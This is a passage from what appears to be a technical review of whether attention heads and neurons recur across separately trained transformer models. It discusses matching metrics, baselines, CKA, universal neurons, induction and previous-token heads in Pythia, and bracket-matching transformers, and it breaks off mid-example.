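The study's closest thing to a baseline is commonness, the average similarity between a head and the other heads in its layer. Much like stability, commonness is high in early and late layers and low in the middle. Bali and colleagues conclude that middle-layer heads are the most distinctive. But high commonness also means that an early head would score well against almost any partner in its layer, so a high stability score in early layers is weaker evidence of a true match.

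Suppose an early layer had a stability of 0.95 and a commonness of 0.90, and a middle layer had 0.70 and 0.20. The best match would beat an arbitrary partner by 0.05 in the early layer and by 0.50 in the middle one. These numbers are invented, but the study does not rule out a pattern like this. It shows that the raw similarity of the best match dips in the middle layers, but it does not show whether middle-layer heads are less reproducible once chance similarity is subtracted.

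Having more candidates also raises the maximum on average. If similarities were random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 8 would average 0.89 and the best of 16 would average 0.94. The gap between the most and least stable layers was slightly smaller in 16-head models than in 8-head ones, but this may be due only to the larger number of candidates.

### One partner for each head

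Best-match scoring also allows several heads to claim the same partner. Suppose an anchor layer has two heads. One has similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the two heads in the other copy, and the other has similarities of 0.85 and 0.4:

| | Head A in the other copy | Head B in the other copy |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor head 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Anchor head 2 | 0.85 | 0.40 |

Both anchor heads choose A, and the average stability is 0.875. If each must have a different partner, the best matching pairs 1 with A and 2 with B, and the average falls to 0.65. The first average counts A twice, so it doesn't show that the other copy has only one head of this kind.

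Finding the best one-to-one pairing of heads is an assignment problem. There are about 479 million ways to pair 12 heads with 12 others, but standard methods such as the Hungarian algorithm find the best one quickly without checking them all. Bali and colleagues consider it an advantage that their score doesn't require this step. The score doesn't depend on the order of the heads, but it can still match two heads in one copy to the same head in the other.

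Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, matched heads one to one between five copies of BERT trained from different seeds. They compared the heads' weighted averages of value vectors, before the output matrix, instead of their attention patterns. The matching has two stages:

1. For each pair of heads, they correlate every output dimension of one head with every output dimension of the other over many tokens. They then pair the dimensions one to one so that the total correlation is as high as possible. This total is the pair's score.
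2. They pair the heads of the layer one to one so that the sum of these scores is as high as possible.

Verma and Elbayad matched heads in order to merge models, and merging provides a practical test of the matching. Averaging the weights of two separately trained models usually produces a model that performs much worse than either, partly because it blends heads that do different jobs. Verma and Elbayad first reordered the parts of one model to line up with the other, which doesn't change what the model computes, and then averaged the weights. Across the ten pairs of copies, error consistently rose less than it did with plain averaging. The matching therefore captures some structure that the copies share. It is less clear how much of that structure is in the heads, because the method also reorders the feed-forward layers and the residual stream. The method may also underestimate how similar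 some heads are, because it can reorder the dimensions inside a head but cannot rotate them.

One-to-one matching can also mislead when copies contain different numbers of a given type of head. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes retrained two-layer attention-only models in which some copies have one previous-token head and one induction head, while others have two of each. One-to-one matching between such copies would pair the extra induction head with an unrelated head, even though both copies contain induction heads. Best match shows whether a type of head is present, and one-to-one matching shows whether the whole layer has the same composition, so reporting both would be more informative.

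### Comparing what heads write

Another option is to compare heads by the part of the residual stream they write to. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 dimensions, and each head's output is confined to a subspace of 64. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measured the overlap of two such subspaces by

$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i$$

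where $m$ is the dimension of the subspaces (64 here) and the $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between them. The smallest angle is the one between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already used, and so on. The overlap is 64 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also compared their results with the overlap of random subspaces, a kind of baseline the stability score lacks. The average overlap of two random 64-dimensional subspaces in 768 dimensions is $64^2/768$, or about 5.3.

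They used the measure within single models to see which earlier heads feed which later ones. In a two-layer attention-only model, only two pairs of heads had a large overlap between what the first-layer head writes and what the second-layer head reads into its keys. Each paired one of the two leading previous-token heads with the top induction head, as the two-head mechanism for induction predicts.

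McCann found that the residual streams of copies of Pythia-70m differ by a random rotation. If that holds for other models, using the measure between them takes an extra step. Without it, two heads that do exactly the same job in two copies of GPT-2 small would have an overlap of about 5.3 out of 64, the same as two unrelated heads, so the measure would miss the match.

The remedy is to fit the rotation first, which is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the two copies' residual stream vectors on the same text, the problem is to find the rotation $R$, possibly including a reflection, that minimizes $\lVert XR - Y\rVert$. The solution is $R = UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $X^\top Y$. McCann fitted $R$ on a single batch of text. A dictionary of features from one copy then explained at most 2.5 percentage points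 less of the variance in another copy than in its own.

McCann also found that a high cosine similarity between best-matched parts did not mean that one could replace the other. Before the rotation, 98% of the features had a counterpart in the other copy's dictionary with a cosine above 0.5. Previous work had treated such figures as proof that models learn the same features, but the dictionary did not work on the other copy.

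A stricter test is whether removing matched parts has the same effect in each copy. McCann aligned the weights of small bracket-matching transformers trained from different seeds, then used the effects of removing components in one copy to predict the effects in the others. The correlations between predicted and measured effects ranged from 0.52 to 0.69, well below the 0.99 threshold he had set in advance. None of these studies combines a fitted rotation with a comparison of the outputs of individual heads, so it isn't known how many heads in separately trained language models would match on both attention and output.

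### Is the residual stream more stable than the heads?

Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream is much more similar between copies than the attention heads are, and suggest it as firmer ground for universal circuits. They measured this similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is also a cosine, but between different objects. For each copy, CKA builds a table of how similar the model's vectors for every pair of inputs are, and centres it so that its rows and columns average zero. With $K$ and $L$ as the tables for two copies,

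$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{a,b} K_{ab}L_{ab}}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert L\rVert}$$

Rotating either stream leaves the similarities between its vectors unchanged, so CKA needs neither a matching step nor a fitted rotation.

The CKA of a whole layer and the best-match cosine of a head's attention pattern are on different scales, so a CKA of 0.9 beside a stability score of 0.7 does not show that the stream is more stable. CKA also has a chance level. In its simplest (linear) form, two unrelated sets of $n$ random vectors with $d$ entries each have a CKA of roughly $d/(d+n)$, which is about 0.84 for 100 vectors with 512 entries, the width of the smaller models. Real activations vary along far fewer directions, which lowers this figure, and Bali and colleagues used a different form of CKA. But they give no chance level for CKA either, although they note elsewhere in the paper that such indices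 can mislead.

The residual stream starts from the token embeddings, so two copies with entirely different heads could also each produce similar vectors for two occurrences of the word "fox", and CKA would count that as agreement between the copies.

The conclusion may still be right. Copies that predict text equally well must carry much of the same information to their last layer, and the success of McCann's rotations is independent evidence that their streams agree apart from their coordinates. But the study doesn't establish how much more stable the stream is than the heads.

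### Universal neurons

A study of neurons, the individual units in feed-forward layers, shows what a matching score looks like with a baseline built in. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 trained from different seeds. For each neuron $i$ in one copy, they computed the correlation $\rho$ between its activations and those of every neuron $j$ in another copy, over 100 million tokens, and kept the highest. They then repeated the search after randomly mixing the other copy's neurons, layer by layer. The mixed units carry the same information as the layer, but none of them corresponds to a single neuron. With $\bar\rho$ as the correlations with the mixed units, the excess correlation averages the difference over the four other copies $m$:

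$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho^{(m)}_{ij} - \max_j \bar{\rho}^{(m)}_{ij}\right)$$

Apart from the subtraction, this has the same form as the stability score.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) qualified in GPT-2 medium, as did just over 1% in Pythia-160m and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Most universal neurons had a clear interpretation, such as responding when the previous token contains a comma.

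They also checked how much the best match varied from copy to copy, which an average cannot show. The correlation between a neuron and its best match in each copy differed by an average of only 0.049 between the highest and lowest copies, or 0.105 for universal neurons. A neuron with a close match in one copy therefore usually had one in all of them.

The percentages depend heavily on the cut-off, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to five copies of GPT-2 small. Late in training, 11.3% of neurons were universal with a cut-off of 0.4, 5.7% with 0.5 and 2.4% with 0.6. With the 0.5 cut-off, the share had risen only slightly from 4.7% in the first quarter of training.

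Scores of 0.70 and above for heads and 1 to 5% for neurons don't show that heads are far more universal, because the two figures measure different things. The head score is an average similarity with no baseline, while the neuron figure is the share of neurons that pass a fairly strict cut-off after a baseline is subtracted. Correlation also removes each neuron's average activation before comparing, whereas the cosine of two attention patterns is raised by weight that nearly every head puts on the same tokens. Applying the method of Gurnee and colleagues to heads would require a suitable control, such as the best match among heads from an untrained copy, or among patterns with their columns shuffled within the limits of the causal mask.

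Evidence from neurons suggests that the components shared between copies matter more, which is the opposite of the claim about unstable heads. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have large weights. This suggests that the model relies on them, since training with weight decay shrinks weights that do little. Nandan and colleagues report that zeroing the universal neurons changed predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others, about 94% of the neurons, had minimal effect. That result is surprising enough to need an independent check. Heads may differ from neurons in this respect, but there is no general rule that the components copies don't share matter most.

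### Attention without matched heads

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, take the position that heads in different models do not correspond, so they avoid matching them. For each head, they multiply the attention a token receives by the length of the vector the head writes from it, as in norm-based analysis, and average over the attending positions. They then add up the results from all heads to get one number per token for the whole model.

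They computed this profile for 67 language models from different developers, on 850 documents. They removed the average effect of a token's position to guard against agreement that comes only from a shared sink at the start. Each model's profile had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the other models on the same document, compared with 0.02 for the consensus on a different document. The different-document comparison is the kind of null baseline that the head-matching study lacks, and the gap between the two correlations leaves little doubt that models agree on which tokens get attention overall.

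Models with different architectures distribute attention differently across their depth. Maiorca and colleagues also calculated each head's share of the model's total attention, averaged the shares within ten bands of depth, and compared the resulting profiles. Profiles from two halves of the documents correlated at 0.99 within one model, while profiles from models of different architectures correlated at 0.37. Those models differ in much more than their random seed, so the lower figure doesn't show how much retrained copies of one model would differ.

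Agreement on the tokens is also not evidence of a shared mechanism. Maiorca and colleagues measured how strongly a model's predictions respond to small changes in each token, a method that also works for Mamba and RWKV-4, two kinds of language model without attention heads. The most influential tokens in those models were largely the ones that transformers attend to, and the models' influence profiles matched transformer attention about as closely as a transformer's own influence profile did.

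## When and where specialised heads appear across seeds, sizes and model families

Researchers can also compare models on a single behaviour, such as attending to the previous token, instead of pairing whole attention patterns. They score every head for that behaviour and check whether each model has at least one head that scores highly. This test is much easier to pass than getting a high stability score, because it doesn't matter what the model's other heads do or which layer the high-scoring head is in.

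### Five kinds of correspondence

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Sean Trott of the University of California, San Diego, argues that "the same head" can mean several things. Neurophysiologists face a similar problem when they compare cells between animals, and they use gene expression, function, timing and wiring to do it. Trott proposes five axes for comparing model components:

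- Function: the heads meet the same functional definition, wherever they are in each model.
- Position: they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- Development: they appear at the same point in training, for example after 2 billion tokens.
- Relation: they interact with other components in the same way.
- Configuration: they correspond to the same region or geometric structure, for example in weight space.

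Trott thinks two components must at least share a function to count as the same, and that agreement on the other axes adds confidence. His best candidate for a general component is the induction head, which he thinks satisfies every axis except configuration. Under the mechanistic definition, an induction head automatically satisfies the relational axis, because an induction circuit includes a previous-token head. This doesn't follow for heads that researchers identify by their behaviour.

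He also expects a mechanism to be more general if it operates directly on tokens and clearly helps predict the next one, and less general if researchers define it by a human concept. Previous-token heads meet the first two conditions. If researchers cannot show that these heads are general, they have little hope of showing it for more complex ones.

### Previous-token heads in 36 training runs

Trott tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models that come with checkpoints saved during training. He used nine seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) and examined each run at 16 checkpoints. The test text was ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, the score of head $h$ is its average attention to the previous token:

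$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

A head that spreads its attention evenly over all available tokens would score about 0.14 on a 20-token sentence. Trott averaged the scores over sentences and recorded the highest-scoring head in each run at each checkpoint.

In all four sizes, this highest score rose sharply around step 1,000, after about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 runs, with the training step as its only input, explained 95% of the variance. The trajectories of two seeds of the same size correlated at 0.99 on average, and those of different sizes at 0.95. The first checkpoints of each run also show how the best head scores before the model has learned much, a baseline that the head-matching study by Bali and colleagues lacks.

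An average correlation of 0.95 shows that the runs form these heads at about the same time, to within a factor of two or so, but not that the heads end up equally strong. Most of the checkpoints come from the first 1,000 steps, before or during the rise, and the step number roughly doubles from one to the next (256, 512, 1,000). If each trajectory jumped from a low value to a high one, two runs that jumped at the same checkpoint would correlate at 1, even if one ended at 0.9 and the other at 0.4. If one run was high at the last five checkpoints and the other only at the last four, they would still correlate at 0.86.

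Larger models formed previous-token heads slightly earlier, and their highest scores rose more steeply and peaked higher. This may be partly because larger models have more heads. The 14M model has 24 heads and the 410M model has 384, and the best of 384 will tend to score higher than the best of 24 even if the heads are no more specialised. Scoring random sets of 24 heads from the larger model would show how much this matters. Tracking only the highest score also hides changes in which head is best, since the best head at step 2,000 may not be the best one at the end.

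The layer where heads formed was less consistent than the timing. The 14M model has six layers, and its strongest previous-token head formed in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. Across sizes, Trott found only limited evidence of a peak in the middle layers. When he instead scored heads by dividing attention to the previous token by attention to the current one, the timing results stayed qualitatively the same, but the layer results did not.

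Trott's experiment shows that an attention pattern recurs, which is a necessary first step towards showing that a function recurs. Trott did not test how these heads affect the models' predictions.

### Heads that resolve ambiguous words

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that help a model use context to distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, and they intervened on those heads. They used pairs of sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", for which people had rated how related the two meanings of "lamb" are. They then measured the distance between the model's two vectors for "lamb". Over 504 pairs, these distances explained 15% of the variance in human ratings for Pythia-14M and 52% for Pythia-410M, compared with 64% for agreement between people.

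In the main copy of the 14M model, attention from the noun to the disambiguating word (the cue) rose in two layer 3 heads as the model's score improved. By the end of training, head 2 put 76% of the noun's attention on the cue on average. But the cue always came immediately before the noun in these sentences, so an ordinary previous-token head would show the same pattern.

They therefore inserted extra words, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Head 2 now attended mainly to "of", while head 1 still attended to "friendly". Neither head reliably attended to the cue when it was a verb or a noun elsewhere in the sentence. In the 410M model, several heads kept attending to the cue through all these changes, which fits a general role in disambiguation much better.

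Rivière and Trott tested the chosen heads' function by setting the heads' query and key weights to zero and comparing the damage with that from zeroing other heads in the same layers as controls. In the 14M model, zeroing the chosen heads removed about 21 percentage points more of the intact score than zeroing the controls. In the 410M model, zeroing the six best candidates removed less than one point more on average, and there was no clear difference in the layer that predicted human ratings best. The attention patterns were more convincing in the larger model, but the evidence that any of these heads was needed was weaker, possibly because other heads do the same work.

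The causal tests also showed that the importance of individual heads shifted within one training run. Zeroing head 1 of the small model did more harm early on, and zeroing head 2 did more harm later. Rivière and Trott tentatively call this "passing the baton".

They then repeated the search for candidate heads in nine seeds of Pythia-14M. The largest changes in attention to the cue came between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in every seed. The head that attended most to the cue was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

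This may largely repeat Trott's result rather than independently confirm it, because both studies used the nine Pythia-14M seeds and the cue in the original sentences is the previous token. Rivière and Trott did not repeat the inserted-words test or the ablations on the other seeds, so it is unknown how many seeds have a head that, like head 1, follows the cue when it is further away.

### Head types in four runs of a two-layer model

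In a very small model, researchers can classify every head instead of looking only for the best one. George Wang and colleagues did this in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, using an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads. They trained four copies from different seeds. The table gives each head's layer and number, both counted from zero:

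| Run | Current-token head | Previous-token heads | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:5 | 0:1, 0:4 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:6 | 0:1 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:2 | 0:4 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:6 | 0:0, 0:3 | 1:1, 1:3 |

Every run has all three types of head, but the number of each type and their places within the layer vary. Each type appears in the same layers in every run, as expected in a two-layer model, because an induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer and two layers allow only one such arrangement. A six-layer model allows several, and the position of the previous-token head does vary between seeds of Pythia-14M.

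The named types account for only three to five of the 16 heads in each run. Wang and colleagues call the other 11 to 13 "multigram heads", because ablating them mostly harms prediction of common token sequences, typically three or four tokens long. The category holds all the leftover heads, so two heads in it may have little in common.

They also compared how the heads develop, using the refined local learning coefficient, which measures a head's complexity. They estimate it from how much the model's loss changes when they randomly perturb only that head's weights. Heads of the same type had similar curves over training, and groupings fitted to the first run mostly carried over to the other three. There were exceptions, such as run 3, where the groupings did not separate the current-token head from the others. This is evidence for the head types that doesn't come from attention patterns,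 but it covers only four runs of a model with 3 million parameters.

Heads of the same type can still differ. In run 1, head 1:6 mattered more than the other induction head for repeated patterns containing punctuation and special characters, which are common in code.

### From small models to large ones

Models of different sizes differ in more than their random seed. Olsson and colleagues found that language models of every size they studied form induction heads at a similar, early stage of training, except for one-layer models, which don't form them, as expected from the two-head mechanism. The heads form during a short phase visible as a bump in the training loss, and most of the model's in-context learning ability appears at the same time. Whether the heads cause this improvement is a separate question.

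Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, extended the comparison to whole circuits. They used Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with 154 checkpoints each. One of their tasks is to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Another is to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. For each model, task and checkpoint, they did the following:

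1. They estimated how much the loss would change if a connection between two components carried its signal from a corrupted prompt, such as one where Mary gives the drink. They used gradients to estimate this for every connection at once.
2. They kept the highest-scoring connections and looked for the smallest set that achieved at least 80% of the full model's performance. This set is the circuit.
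3. They scored each attention head in the circuit for behaviours known from earlier work and added up the scores for each behaviour.

The behaviours included induction and those of three other types of head. Successor heads make the next item in a sequence more likely, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Name-mover heads attend to the correct name and copy it. Copy suppression heads attend to earlier words and lower the probability of those the model already strongly predicts.

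Most models developed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and successor heads appeared around the same time. Name-mover heads emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Copy suppression heads emerged on the same timescale, but their speed and strength varied. Larger models did not always learn faster. On the name task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned at a pace closer to that of the 160-million-parameter model.

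All Pythia models train on batches of 2.1 million tokens, so 2 billion tokens is always about 1,000 updates. Comparing Pythia models therefore can't show whether timing depends on the number of tokens or the number of updates. Olsson and colleagues' models formed induction heads after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens, which suggests that the early timing isn't peculiar to Pythia.

The heads that carry out these behaviours can change during training. Tigges and colleagues found that a head may later perform its role more weakly, or stop performing it, without any loss in task performance. The membership of a circuit sometimes changes considerably, even late in training. But they conclude that on the name task, the overall algorithm stays the same during training and is similar in models of very different sizes. If so, a list of the heads involved could be out of date after further training, but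 a description such as "some heads find the name that should come next and copy it" would still hold.

Tigges and colleagues did not compare seeds, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance. They also scored heads only for behaviours that researchers had already described in other models, so a new type of head that is important in a circuit could be missing from these totals.

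Their results also show that heads with the same label and general behaviour can have opposite effects on a task, so the label alone doesn't establish a head's role. In GPT-2 small, where researchers first traced the name circuit, copy suppression heads lower the probability of the correct name and so make performance worse. In Pythia, they mostly lower the probability of the wrong name, which appears twice in the prompt, and so improve performance.

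### From one model family to another

The best evidence that different model families share a head role comes from successor heads. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", or a number into the next one, in large language models of different architectures and sizes. They also traced this behaviour to a shared set of "mod 10" features, which represent a number's remainder after division by 10 (its last digit). Shared features are stronger evidence than shared behaviour alone, because models could count upwards in many ways. But the heads are polysemantic, so the label "successor head" describes only part of what each one does.

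Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, had more mixed results for number comparison. They gave six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", which all six answered correctly at least 98% of the time. For each pair of numbers, one prompt had the answer "Yes" and the other, with the numbers swapped, had the answer "No". The researchers ran the second prompt but replaced one head's output at the last position with its output from the first. This is activation patching. They scored each head by how far the replacement moved the model's logits towards those for the first prompt, where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete shift:

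| Model | Layers | Top head (layer:head) | Its score | Next two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 17:1 | 0.32 | 0.28, 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 24:5 | 0.37 | 0.20, 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 22:5 | 0.33 | 0.17, 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18:15 | 0.22 | 0.13, 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 15:4 | 0.23 | 0.09, 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 25:8 | 0.08 | 0.07, 0.07 |

In all four models from Alibaba's Qwen family, the top head is between 61% and 67% of the way through the network. Bhardia and colleagues also plotted the vectors along their two directions of greatest variation. In the Qwen models, "Yes" and "No" prompts separated clearly in the output of the top heads but not in the input to their layer. In Llama, the prompts had already separated by layer 13, two layers before the top head. In Gemma, they had begun to separate by layer 18, seven layers before its top head. The researchers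 conclude that the Qwen heads create the "greater than" signal, while the top heads in Llama and Gemma amplify an existing one.

Two details weaken this contrast. Bhardia and colleagues report that neither Llama nor Gemma has a sharply distinguished head. That fits Gemma, but Llama's top head scores 2.6 times as high as the next, a larger ratio than in any of the Qwen models. The plots also show only two directions. A model may represent the answer along a direction with less variation, so the lack of separation before the Qwen heads doesn't prove the signal is absent there. Training a linear classifier on all the dimensions would be a better test.

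The circuit is also less consistent within the Qwen family than they claim. They measured how much one head affects the answer through a later head. The strongest link into a top head scored 0.25 in Qwen3-1.7B and 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3B, but no link scored above about 0.06 in Qwen2.5-7B or above 0.02 in Qwen3-4B. The published links for Qwen3-4B also involve head 6 of layer 22, although patching had singled out head 5. The evidence for a shared circuit of connected heads is therefore reasonable for the two smaller models and weak for the two larger ones.

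Family and size are also hard to separate here, because Llama and Gemma are the two largest models. The largest Qwen model has the lowest top score in its family, as we would expect if larger models spread this computation over more heads. Bhardia and colleagues acknowledge that Llama and Gemma might have a circuit too distributed for their methods to find. The study is a good reason not to assume that a head-level account of one family applies to another, but doesn't establish that the mechanisms differ.

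### Why shared roles are compatible with low similarity

Bali and colleagues found an average head stability of only about 0.70 in one middle layer, while Trott found that previous-token heads formed on the same schedule across copies of the model. These results are compatible because a role can be found in every model if each has just one suitable head, whereas a layer's average stability includes all of its heads.

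In a layer of 12 heads, two might have well-defined roles and score 0.98 because each has a close counterpart in every copy. If the other ten score 0.65, the layer averages about 0.70, even though both roles recur in every copy. These numbers are invented, but the two-layer models of Wang and colleagues show that the named roles can cover a minority of heads.

Copies can also divide a role differently. For example, one copy might have a head that attends only to the previous token, while another has two heads that each split their attention equally between the previous token and the first token. On a long text, the single head's similarity to each of the other two is about 0.71, so neither is a close match, even though both copies can retrieve the previous token.

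Differences in position explain little of the low similarity, since the scores rose only slightly when Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer.

The choice of text probably contributes too. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads on repeated random tokens, while Bali and colleagues compared heads on ordinary prompts, which are unlikely to repeat long sequences. Two polysemantic heads could behave identically on repeated random tokens but differently on ordinary prompts.

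Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, generalise from the findings of Tigges and colleagues and of Rivière and Trott. They argue that if the components that carry out a task vary, a claim such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes an accidental feature of one model. In their view, a scientific theory should describe mechanisms at a level of abstraction that stays the same across models.

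This is sensible, but vague descriptions make generality easier to claim. "Some head attends to the previous token" will hold for more models than "head 2 of layer 3 attends to the previous token", but it predicts less about any one of them. More abstract descriptions don't always generalise, either. Biderman and colleagues note that in several settings even the high-level mechanism varies between models, and that models with different mechanisms behave differently on unusual inputs.

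## Small models trained on tasks whose solution is known

Researchers can check their interpretations of attention patterns in small transformers trained on artificial tasks, because they can work out what a correct solution must compute and compare it with what the heads appear to do. This isn't possible in a language model, because nobody knows the full computation behind its attention patterns.

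### Matching brackets with almost any pattern

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers trained on bracket matching. By "myopic" they mean examining one component at a time. Their strings come from a bounded Dyck language, which has $k$ types of bracket nested at most $D$ levels deep. With two types, "([][])" is a valid string and "([)]" is not. The model reads a string from left to right and predicts the next bracket. After "([][]", the only valid closing bracket is ")", because only "(" is still open.

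A programmer would solve this with a stack, a list that gains an entry when a bracket opens and loses its last entry when one closes. The corresponding attention pattern is easy to recognise because each position attends to the last bracket still open. Earlier studies had proposed this pattern, and someone inspecting the heads would look for it.

Wen and colleagues proved that a correct model doesn't need it. Their main theorem concerns a two-layer model whose first layer records only the type and depth of each bracket. Suppose the string so far ends in a closing bracket $q$. Let $s_q(t)$ be the second layer's attention score for a bracket $t$, and let $v_t$ be the vector that the OV circuit makes from $t$. Before the softmax divides by the total, $t$ contributes $e^{s_q(t)}v_t$. The division only rescales the sum of these contributions, and a normalisation step then removes the scale, so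 only the direction of the sum matters. The rest of the argument resembles the pumping lemma, a theorem about repeating part of a string without leaving the language:

1. Inserting a matched pair such as "[]" doesn't change which brackets are still open, so it must not change the prediction.
2. Insert the pair many times. If the contributions of "[" and "]" don't cancel, their sum grows with every copy until it swamps everything else. Strings that need different closing brackets would then get the same prediction.
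3. The two contributions must therefore cancel, which means that $e^{s_q([)}v_{[} = -e^{s_q(])}v_{]}$.
4. The value vectors don't depend on $q$, so the ratio of the two exponentials can't depend on it either.

The result is the balance condition:

$$s_q([) - s_q(]) = a \quad \text{for every closing bracket } q$$

The constant $a$ can differ for each bracket type and depth, and the condition puts very few limits on the attention pattern. Wen and colleagues also proved a converse, that if the first layer's vectors are linearly independent, a model that meets the condition can solve the task at any length, given suitable value vectors and a six-layer feed-forward network to read the result.

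Here are two patterns for the last position of "([][]" that both work. Let $p$ and $r$ be perpendicular vectors. In both cases the value of "(" is $p$ and the value of "[" is $r$:

| | ( | [ | ] | [ | ] | Value of "]" | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform pattern ($a = 0$) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | $-r$ | $0.20\,p$ |
| Skewed pattern ($a = \ln 4$) | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.09 | $-4r$ | $0.09\,p$ |

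Both outputs point in the direction of $p$, so the next layer receives the information that "(" is still open. But the skewed pattern puts nearly three quarters of its weight on square brackets that have already closed. Someone reading it would wrongly guess that the model is about to predict "]".

In the standard GPT architecture, a condition similar to the theorem's is still necessary but no longer sufficient, because the head's output in the example shrinks as the string gets longer, and the model adds it to a residual stream that doesn't shrink.

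### What the trained bracket models did

A proof that odd solutions exist doesn't show that training finds them, so Wen and colleagues trained two- and three-layer models from different seeds on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All the models reached more than 97% accuracy. Wen and colleagues compared the models' attention patterns on the same 19-bracket strings by summing the squared differences between all the attention weights. Two random patterns differ by 3.33 on this measure. The trained models differed by 5 to 9 in layer 2 and by about 24 to 26 in layer 3. In layer 1 they differed by less than 0.3, and in the three-layer models that layer's attention was close to uniform.

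Trained models differ more than random patterns do because the random patterns spread their weight over many positions, which keeps any two of them fairly close. Two patterns that put all of each row's weight on a single position, and agree only in the first row, would differ by 36. So the trained heads concentrate their attention, but in different places in different copies.

Another experiment qualifies these results. It used incomplete strings to compare models with an ordinary first layer to models with the simplified first layer that the theorem assumes. The attention patterns of the ordinary models differed by 11.92 or 14.51, depending on how the models encoded position, while those of 30 models with the simplified layer differed by only 0.34. Changing the fixed vectors in the simplified layer produced different patterns, most of them not stack-like. But when those vectors stayed the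 same, retraining produced much the same pattern each time, even though the theorem allows many. Wen and colleagues trace the large differences between ordinary models to some heads attending mostly to the current position and others mostly to the first. Some of that difference may only reflect where unused attention goes.

The clearest case of a misleading pattern comes from models trained to copy sequences of brackets. Copying requires no attention, because the residual stream already carries each bracket to its own output. Yet in a four-layer model with over 96% accuracy, one layer attended to closing brackets and another to particular bracket types. These patterns are easy to describe but don't explain how the model copies.

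One such model is enough to refute the claim that a clear pattern always reveals the algorithm, but it doesn't show how often patterns mislead in language models. The bracket task leaves attention patterns free to vary because matched pairs must cancel, and ordinary text may have no close equivalent. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that interpretable patterns can emerge, and that their theorems cover which solutions exist but not which ones training favors. They also note that their results don't rule out finding a particular model's circuit by examining its parts together.

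### One computation spread over several heads

The bracket theorem concerns a layer with one head. In a layer with several heads, each head may do only part of a computation, so the computation may not appear in any one head's attention pattern.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) examines this with factored processes, in which several hidden processes run in parallel and together determine each token. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) had used five such processes. At every step, each process emits a hidden symbol, and each of the 432 possible combinations of symbols has its own token. The model receives only the tokens, which don't directly indicate that there are five processes.

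To predict the next token as well as possible, the model must track what the text so far implies about each process. Tracking the five processes separately takes 10 dimensions, and tracking all their joint states takes 242. After training, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the model's residual stream activations, and each process had its own subspace, perpendicular to the others.

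*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* finds that a model need not have one head for each process. The task determines only the total that all heads together add to each subspace, and the heads can split this total in many ways. Some heads specialise in one process, some combine with others to update a single process, and some contribute to several unrelated ones. The split depends on the mathematical properties of the processes, the number of heads and the course of training.

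A small invented example shows how two uninformative patterns can add up to an exact computation. Two heads each attend to two tokens, and their OV circuits scale the information about processes A and B as follows:

| | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Scaling of A | Scaling of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3 | −2 |
| Head 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −2 | 3 |

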